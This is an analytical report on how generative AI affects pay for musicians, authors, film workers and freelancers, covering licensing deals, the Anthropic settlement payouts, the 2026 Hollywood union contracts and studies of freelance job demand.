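A licence requirement would burden small developers more if copyright owners charged a fixed fee than if they took a share of revenue. If a label demands $50 million in advance, the fee adds 50 cents to each song for a developer that sells 100 million songs, but only 5 cents for one that sells a billion. A licence that costs 30% of revenue takes the same proportion from both. Developers who give away open-weight models have no subscription revenue to share, so a licence requirement could end many free releases. Companies that sell access would then face less competition,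 and subscribers could end up paying more.

Small rights holders could lose as well. If checking ownership and agreeing terms costs $500 per owner, a developer would spend $50 million on 100,000 independent musicians before paying any of them. Signing only the major labels would be cheaper. The independents would then get no fee but still have to compete with the licensed model's music.

The case for requiring licences is that freelancers and self-published authors have little to bargain with except the right to refuse training. A stock illustrator cannot set the price of an image or stop buyers from choosing AI images instead, but a developer might need the illustrator's permission to train on it. This right has already worked for the record labels, since Udio and Suno ignored them before the lawsuits and changed their products afterwards. If training required no licence anywhere, no creator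 could demand changes like these.

This argument is stronger for owners of large catalogues than for the people it is usually meant to help. A single illustrator gains no leverage by refusing a licence, and one musician's songs make no difference to Suno. A licence also does not stop a model from replacing the people whose work it was trained on. The fee covers past work, while the loss is in future commissions, so a 20-year-old composer with no back catalogue faces the competition but receives no fee.

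The evidence so far suggests that catalogue owners do not control who can build a music generator. Suno and Udio built theirs without licences, and Suno has more than two million paying subscribers. But the owners can make a developer pay for years of litigation, which favours developers with rich investors. Clear rules would help small companies, even if the rules required payment, provided that owners had to sell licences to everyone on the same terms.

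### Musicians against their own labels

In 2024 the major record labels told the courts that Suno and Udio were replacing human artists and diluting the royalty pools they are paid from. After the settlements, the developers could use the recordings with the labels' permission, and musicians began to ask what share they would get. On 5 June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, the union for session players and other professional musicians, sued Universal over its deal with Udio and Warner over its deals with both companies. The union filed an amended complaint on 24 July.

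The dispute concerns Article 21 of the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, the union's contract with the majors. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*, the union says a label must notify it and pay the musicians whenever the label uses a recording for a purpose the contract does not cover. The union argues that training a generative model is such a "new use". It says the labels neither paid the musicians nor identified the recordings, thousands of which are covered by the contract.

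Universal calls the clause "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision". On this reading, a label that puts a recording to a new use must pay the rate that another union agreement sets for that use. If a film-maker uses an album track, for example, the session players receive the film rate. No union agreement sets a rate for AI training, so under this reading Universal owes nothing. Warner says the union is trying to get a judge to strengthen its position in contract talks.

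Universal's reading is easier for a court to apply, because a ruling for the union would require the court to work out a price that the contract does not contain. But under Universal's reading, the clause protects musicians least when a technology is new, which is when the first deals set the pattern for later ones. The two sides are now negotiating their next contract, with AI as a central issue. If the union loses in court, it can still demand a rate in those negotiations, but it would have to give up something else or threaten to withhold work.

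*AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the labels' motions to dismiss the case were before Judge Edgardo Ramos in September. If Ramos lets the case continue, Universal and Warner may have to hand over their confidential contracts and reveal which recordings the developers received. Without those documents, musicians cannot calculate what they might be owed. Houghton also writes that labels keep all the money from such deals, but offers no evidence.

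### What artists can refuse

Public accounts of the deals differ on how much choice artists have. Planet Money reports that Universal lets artists opt in or out of AI training. In *US musicians' union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026), Complete Music Update expects the majors to put their whole catalogues into training without asking, and to seek consent only for particular features. Singers would have to approve copies of their voices, and songwriters remixes.

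Both accounts could be partly right if labels treat training and remixing separately. Udio's planned service will let fans make covers and remixes based on artists who have opted in. If an artist declines, fans would not be able to ask for that artist by name, but the model might still have learned from the artist's recordings, and the artist would still face competition from the songs it produces.

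Artists have more control over their voices because a label that owns a recording does not automatically own the singer's voice or likeness. The musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery started a class action against Suno on this basis, over the alleged unauthorized use of voiceprints and likenesses. In November a judge refused to dismiss the case, and The Chicks and 15 other artists joined it (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*). The ruling allows the claims to proceed but does not decide whether Suno did anything wrong.

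Some independent labels have received licensing offers. In August 2025 ElevenLabs launched a music generator using songs licensed through Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, and the publisher Kobalt, whose artists and writers could choose whether to take part. Because the majors' terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Merlin's members got a comparable price. Independent artists outside such groups have mostly had to sue, and Krystle Delgado, a lawyer and musician, is co-leading a class action for them against Suno and Udio.

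Songwriters signed to the majors face the same secrecy. Tiffany Red, who wrote "Replay" for Zendaya while signed to Universal, asked Planet Money what percentage of a settlement that included the song would reach her. Unlike streaming royalties, a lump sum for a whole catalogue isn't tied to a count of plays, so the label has to choose a formula for dividing it. Dividing it by streams would favour stars, while dividing it equally among songs would favour people with many little-heard songs.

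### Where Anthropic's $1.5 billion goes

The settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic* gives the clearest figures on how such money reaches creators. Anthropic still faced a trial over its pirated library after Alsup's ruling, and it agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the files. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) puts the payment at $3,100 per title, which implies about 484,000 titles.

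Authors will receive much less than that. The judge set aside roughly $101.5 million for the lawyers, or about $210 a title, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. By default, the author and publisher of a trade book divide the rest equally, so an author with one qualifying book would get about $1,450. The first payment is about 70% of the award, or about $1,000, according to Authors Guild's *Important Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The first payments were expected to go out in the week of the 23rd, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website in November.

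Many authors get nothing from the settlement because it covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, which exceeds the number of books covered, though duplicates account for some of the difference. Registration costs $45 to $65, and traditional publishers usually arrange it, but many self-published authors do not register their books. Newcomers who entered the market because publishing became cheap are therefore among the least likely to be paid.

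The division of the award between authors and publishers is also in dispute. PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026) reports that the association, in a letter of 27 October, said the process for resolving conflicting claims is confusing, has software faults and favours publishers. Academic authors risk losing more of the award than novelists because they often sign their copyright over to the publisher, which can then claim a larger share.

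The payment compensates owners for past piracy and does not license future training. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic can buy new books, scan them and train on them without asking anyone. The $3,100 is about four times the $750 minimum that US law sets for an infringed work, but some authors told Veltman it was small compensation for the continuing threat from generative AI. Authors receive it only once, and those who lose sales to AI books will lose them every year.

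### Company deals, collective licences and payments set by law

Copyright owners could receive money from AI developers in three main ways, and each favours different people. Under company licensing, each label or publisher makes its own deal. A collective licence covers the works of all members of a society such as GEMA. Under a statutory payment, the law allows the use without the owner's consent and either sets the fee or appoints a body to set it.

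US digital radio is an example of statutory payment. Services like Pandora's online radio can play any released recording if they pay the official rate. By law, 50% of the money goes to the owner of the recording, 45% to the featured artist and 5% to session players and backing singers. The table compares this split with a company licence, using the 23% average royalty in the majors' new UK contracts in 2021 and assuming that labels share AI income at the same rate.

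| How 100 units of licence money for a recording divide | Label | Featured artist | Session musicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company licence, artist has repaid the advance | 77 | 23 | 0 |
| Company licence, artist has not repaid the advance | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Digital radio's statutory split | 50 | 45 | 5 |

In the second row, the artist's 23 units go towards repaying the advance, so the artist still benefits a little. The statutory split doubles the featured artist's share, and musicians who own their recordings collect both the first 50 units and the next 45. But the split does not determine the size of the fee. If a government set the rate at a quarter of what Universal could negotiate, an artist would get 11 units under the statutory split instead of 23.

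Statutory payment would help small AI developers most, because no owner could refuse them or offer a competitor better terms. Ross could have built its search engine by paying the official rate. An Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence of this kind in December 2025, with royalties based on developers' revenue. The majors would lose the right to choose their partners and to set conditions such as the ban on downloads from Udio, and artists who object to AI on principle would lose the right to refuse.

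Collective licensing keeps that choice and gives small owners somebody to negotiate for them. GEMA had the money and the famous songs needed to sue Suno, which few songwriters could have done alone. In 2024 it proposed that developers of generative music tools pay 30% of their net income. STIM, the Swedish society, introduced a licence for AI training in 2025.

If two million subscribers pay Suno $10 a month, it takes in $240 million a year, and a 30% rate would yield $72 million, ignoring the costs that GEMA would let it deduct. Split equally among 100 million songs, that would be 72 cents per song a year, so a writer of stock music with 500 tracks would get $360 before the societies' costs. If the money were split by streams, nearly 80% would go to songs by the top 1% of artists. Negotiating together makes it more likely that small creators get paid at all, but the sums would not replace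 lost commissions.

A collective licence also needs the large catalogues. Universal can make its own deals, so it has little reason to join a scheme that prices its recordings the same as everyone else's. If only small owners join, developers can ignore them, as they can ignore individual musicians now. Some Nordic countries address this through extended collective licensing, which lets a society that represents enough owners license non-members' works too, though non-members can usually opt out. A society with that reach becomes a powerful intermediary itself. Because of such power, ASCAP and BMI, which license songs to American broadcasters, have operated under antitrust court orders since 1941.

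## Who keeps the savings in studios and freelance work

Licence fees pay for past work, but creative workers earn most of their income from new work, and AI reduces the hours that much of this work takes. The money that used to pay for those hours can stay with the worker or go to an employer, a supplier or a customer, depending on which of them could most easily do without the others.

### Dividing a saving

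When a film studio hires a visual-effects company, the price has to fall between the least the company would accept, s, and the most the studio would pay, b. If β is the fraction of that gap that the company can secure, the price is

p = s + β(b − s)

In a hypothetical example, a studio spends $4 million of a film's $20 million budget on an effects company. The company pays its artists $3.6 million and keeps $0.4 million. The studio's next choice would charge $4.4 million, and the studio and the company split the difference between that price and the artists' pay equally. An AI tool then halves the time the artists need, so their pay falls to $1.8 million.

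| Situation | Studio spends | Effects company keeps | Studio saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $4.0 million | $0.4 million | |
| The two sides fixed the price before the tool arrived | $4.0 million | $2.2 million | 0 |
| Only this company has the tool | $3.1 million | $1.3 million | $0.9 million |
| Rivals have the tool and would charge $2.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.2 million | $2.0 million |
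| The studio can do the work itself for $1.5 million | $1.5 million | 0 | $2.5 million |

The effects company gains while the tool is new but ends up worse off once its competitors have it. Anyone can subscribe to most AI tools, so the studio is likely to get nearly all of the saving when it negotiates its next contract.

At $90,000 a year each, 40 artists cost $3.6 million a year and 20 cost $1.8 million. Hourly pay might rise if few artists knew how to use the tool. Otherwise, all 40 keep their jobs only if studios order about twice as many effects.

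Cheaper effects lead to some extra orders. Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors in July 2025 that AI had helped finish a scene of a collapsing building in the Argentine series *El Eternauta* ten times faster than conventional methods, and that the series could not otherwise have afforded it. Viewers got a better scene but did not pay less, because the prices of cinema tickets and subscriptions don't fall when a production gets cheaper.

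A merger can lower the price without any new technology. Suppose the effects company could have earned a profit of $0.4 million on a job from another studio. Before AI, it would then have refused anything below $4.0 million, and splitting the gap would have given a price of $4.2 million. If the two studios merge, the company loses that alternative and the price falls to $4.0 million.

### Skydance's $6 billion

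Skydance, which bought Paramount in 2025, completed its $111 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026. The combined company owns two of Hollywood's oldest studios, the CBS network, CNN and HBO. It has $87 billion of gross debt and about $10 billion in cash, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Skydance details cost cuts, sets streaming bundle for early next year* (2026).

On 9 November, Skydance promised to save at least $6 billion a year within three years. *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden* (Lang, 2026) lists where the savings will come from, and *Skydance Lays Out Four-Part Plan for at Least $6 Billion in Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives current spending in each area.

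| Area | Yearly saving | Spending in 2026 | Cut | Expected methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate overhead and property | $2.2 billion | $8 billion | 28% | Merging departments, cutting overlapping jobs and office space, using AI for administration |
| Technology | $1.4 billion | $4 billion | 35% | Merging streaming systems and teams, using AI coding tools |
| Marketing | $1.0 billion | $5 billion | 20% | Combining campaigns, spending less on promotion |
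| Outside suppliers | $1.4 billion | $9 billion | 16% | Using fewer suppliers, negotiating cheaper contracts |

Skydance has not said how much of the planned savings will come from AI. It mentions AI only for savings in overhead and technology, which together come to $3.6 billion, so AI could account for at most 60% of the total. The real share is probably much lower, because both areas also include the usual savings from merging two companies. If AI produced a quarter of the savings in those areas, that would be $0.9 billion, or 15% of the total.

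Skydance's previous merger also suggests that a merger alone could plausibly produce savings on the scale now planned. By November 2025, Skydance had raised its savings target for Paramount from $2 billion to $3 billion, with some of the savings coming from several rounds of layoffs, according to Cord Cutters News' *Paramount Releases First Financial Report Since Skydance Merger*. The higher target was a tenth of the revenue Paramount expected for 2026. The target for the new merger is about 12% of the combined company's spending, which is more than $50 billion. The comparison is rough because one figure is a share of revenue and the other a share of spending.

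The four areas cover about half of Skydance's spending. Lang notes that the forecasts do not yet include possible AI savings in film production. Chief executive David Ellison expects AI to make production faster and cheaper and says it will never replace artists. He argues that lower costs could encourage studios to take more risks on original films.

*David Ellison's AI Plan* (Barmack, 2026) reports that he also hopes to use AI to make a film "15 times, 20 times" and learn from audiences' reactions. If each version took 5% of the labour of a conventional film, 20 versions would take as much labour as one conventional film. But the director would have less say over which version reached cinemas.

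Much of the $6 billion may go to lenders. Skydance plans to use spare cash to repay debt, and interest at an assumed 6% would cost $5.2 billion a year. Analysts doubt that it can meet its financial targets without further cuts or asset sales (Manfredi, 2026, *Can Skydance Escape Its $80 Billion Debt Burden?*). Paramount's subscribers did not share in the savings from the earlier merger, since the company announced streaming price rises alongside its higher savings target.

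Suppliers and workers bear the cost. An effects company that could once play Warner off against Paramount now faces a single buyer that plans to use fewer suppliers. Los Angeles County estimates that the merger could reduce local film and television employment by about 4,500 jobs over three years, though it stresses that this is not a forecast of layoffs.

The merger may even delay AI's effects. Lai (2026, *The Real AI Revolution in Hollywood Isn't on Screen*) argues that AI's quickest savings are behind the camera, but that studios struggle to get them because decades of mergers have left them with incompatible systems. Lai works for Google Cloud, which sells services to fix this problem.

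### What writers and actors won in 2026

Hollywood's unions set minimum pay for everyone who works under their contracts, so a studio can't push a writer's fee below that minimum by finding another writer who would accept less. Members of both main unions approved four-year contracts in 2026, with 90.38% in favour at the writers' union (WGA, 2026) and 91.4% at the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA (Screen Daily).

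The writers kept the terms they won by striking in 2023, under which a studio cannot credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it. Their new contract also requires studios to notify the union when they license scripts for AI training and, if asked, to meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". Session musicians are suing record labels for a similar right to notice.

The clause in WGA's *2026 MBA MOA* applies only when an unaffiliated company pays the studio to license scripts and uses them to train a commercial AI system available to the public. It would not cover a private model that a studio trains on its own scripts. When the clause applies, the studio has to discuss sharing the money but doesn't have to share it.

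Most of the writers' minimum rates will rise by a total of 10.9% over the four years. WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that the negotiators accepted a longer contract than usual to get more money for the union's health fund, which will receive an extra $321 million. The fund was short of money partly because the industry had fewer jobs. From July 2027 a writer will have to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for health cover, up from $46,759 in the year from July 2025, so a writer who earns $50,000 could lose it.

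The contract also gives some protection to the jobs where television writers learn their trade. From 2027, more streaming series will have to employ two writers during filming in addition to the showrunner, who runs the series. The rule applies only when the writers' room overlaps with production for up to three weeks.

For actors, the main dispute was over "synthetics", realistic AI characters that are not based on any identifiable actor. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that observers expected the union to demand a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI actress Tilly Norwood. Under it, a producer who used a synthetic would pay the union what a human actor would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not consider it.

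The studios agreed not to cast a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", a phrase the contract does not define. Before casting one, a producer must notify the union and bargain with it. If they disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than a human actor's pay.

Suppose a role would pay a human actor $50,000 and an arbitrator would award $150,000 for breaking the rule. A producer who expects a 40% chance of losing faces an expected cost of $60,000, so hiring the actor is cheaper. At a 10% chance, the expected cost is $15,000, and the synthetic performer is cheaper. The strength of the deterrent will therefore depend on how the first arbitrators interpret the phrase. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that the uncertainty itself discourages studios, as does the delay of about a month that the process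 would involve.

The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists firmer rules on digital replicas, which are AI copies of real actors. For productions that begin filming from July 2027, studios will need an actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica. If an actor supplies a replica, the studio must pay at least the daily minimum. Studios also can't use replicas during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work, since they could otherwise keep filming with copies of the strikers.

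The right to refuse a replica protects actors less when they are easy to replace. SAG-AFTRA told members that, under the 2023 contract, producers could refuse to hire someone who would not agree to one. A star can say no and still get the part, but an actor competing with hundreds of others for one day's work probably cannot. The new contract requires producers to have a business reason for scanning an actor, but they do not have to volunteer it.

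Actors' minimum pay will rise by 3% a year under their new four-year contract with studios, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement*. The 2023 contract raised it by 7%, 4% and 3.5%. The total rise is therefore 12.6% over four years, compared with 15.2% over three. The smaller rises are consistent with weaker bargaining power, but AI need not be the cause. The 2023 deal followed a long strike and a period of high inflation, and the industry has since shrunk.

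### Small films that used AI

If savings went to newcomers, small producers using AI should be reaching paying audiences. Some have, but they used AI only in limited ways. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2022) reportedly cost between $14 million and $25 million and grossed more than $140 million in cinemas. About five people made most of its visual effects, and one of them used Runway's AI software to separate objects from their backgrounds. *The Brutalist* (2024) cost about $10 million and grossed about $50 million. Its makers used AI voice software to correct the actors' Hungarian pronunciation.

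Neither film shows that AI helps outsiders enter the film industry. The software saved a small part of each budget, and both films had established distributors and well-known actors. Brady Corbet, the director of *The Brutalist*, said in 2025 that he and his partner and co-writer, Mona Fastvold, had made no money from their last two films, including *The Brutalist*.

Makers of largely AI-generated films have rarely published both budgets and receipts, so the potential gain is easier to calculate than to observe. Suppose cinemas keep half of ticket sales and a distributor takes 30% of the rest, which leaves the film-maker 35%. A film that costs $1 million must sell about 190,000 tickets at $15 to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $300,000, the film needs to sell only about 57,000, though the cinemas and distributor still take 65% of each ticket.

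### Pay and jobs in artistic occupations

National employment data show less harm than creative workers' complaints would suggest. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, Makridis used a difference-in-differences design to compare artistic occupations in which language models could do or assist with many tasks to those in which they could do few, before and after generative AI spread in late 2022. The data come from employers' wage records, a household survey that also covers the self-employed, and a panel survey that asks the same people about their AI use over time.

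Pay in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others. Most estimates were close to zero and a few were slightly positive. Some estimates showed slower employment growth in these occupations, but the result depended on the method. Working hours changed more clearly than earnings, possibly because people spent more time trying out and revising AI drafts. If so, hourly pay could have dropped even though annual pay did not. Someone who works 42 hours a week instead of 40 for the same salary earns about 5% less per hour.

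The averages in these results may hide losses. The exposure measure covers language models, so it is a poor guide to the effects on illustrators who compete with image generators. Earnings data also exclude people who left the occupation, so average pay rises if the lowest earners leave first. Salaries adjust slowly, whereas a client can suddenly stop commissioning a freelancer.

### Freelance platforms

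In a 2024 article in *Organization Science*, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork, where clients hire people for individual jobs. After ChatGPT appeared, the number of jobs that freelancers in writing-related work got each month fell by 2% relative to those in less affected fields. Their earnings fell by about 5%, so the average job also paid about 3% less. The release of image generators had similar effects on designers and illustrators.

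Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu measured client demand and found a much larger effect. They examined about 1.4 million jobs posted on a large freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to posts for work that AI could not easily do, and posts for image creation fell by 17%. Katell, Aitken and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Industries and GenAI*, quote the 21% as a figure for writing alone, but it also includes coding.

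The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Upwork's established freelancers can keep their regular clients or apply for different work when there are fewer new posts, and the figures for freelancers may leave out people who stop looking for work. The fall in posts for AI-prone work is also measured relative to other posts, so any growth in those makes the fall look larger. The typical established freelancer therefore probably lost nearer 5% than 20% in the first months, while people looking for their first clients faced the larger fall in openings.

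Ole Teutloff, Fabian Braesemann and colleagues sorted more than three million freelance job posts into 116 skill groups. Demand for writing, translation and other skills that ChatGPT could replace fell 20% to 50% below its expected level, and it fell most for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for people who build chatbots nearly tripled, but few illustrators or novelists could move into that work.

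The studies differ on whether experience helps. Hui and colleagues found that a strong record on Upwork gave no protection, and that the best freelancers may even have lost more. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for beginners fell in the fields where AI assists people. Both can be true if the value of experience varies by field. AI narrowed skill gaps between writers in laboratory experiments, and narrower gaps reduce the premium that clients will pay for the best writer. Where someone has to direct and check the AI, clients prefer an experienced freelancer. In both cases, beginners lose if clients give small jobs to a chatbot, because freelancers build a record through those jobs.

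Many creative workers say AI has weakened their position. Of the British creative workers Katell and colleagues surveyed, 68% thought AI had reduced their job security, while 31% thought it had raised their productivity. Among translators, 86% felt less secure. One translator was "no longer commissioned to produce work, but to review AI-generated content". Another respondent found it harder to negotiate rates because AI cost a fraction as much. The project worked with unions and professional associations, so it may have over-represented people who were already worried. The survey also recorded opinions rather than earnings.

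Katell and colleagues also point out that an employer may capture all the time an employee saves, whereas a freelancer who works faster keeps that time. But if clients know that an article now takes half as long and pay half as much for it, the freelancer needs twice as many commissions to earn the same income. The fall in job posts suggests that commissions are getting harder to find.

Bargaining power has therefore moved towards clients in short, standard freelance jobs such as basic copywriting, translation and simple design. Evidence of this shift is weaker for salaried creative staff, whose pay has held up so far. In film and television, mergers have probably weakened suppliers and staff more than AI has. The unions' contracts slow the shift by setting minimum pay and making synthetic actors risky to use, but they cannot make a studio commission more series. They also run until 2030,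 so the unions will be bound by terms they negotiated before knowing what video models will be able to do by then.

Most freelancers can't bargain collectively as the unions do. American screenwriters and actors can bargain together because the law treats them as employees. Illustrators and copywriters who work as independent contractors risk breaking antitrust law if they agree on a minimum price, even when each of them negotiates with a much larger company. The European Commission relaxed its approach in 2022, saying it would not act against self-employed people without staff who bargain collectively with large clients.
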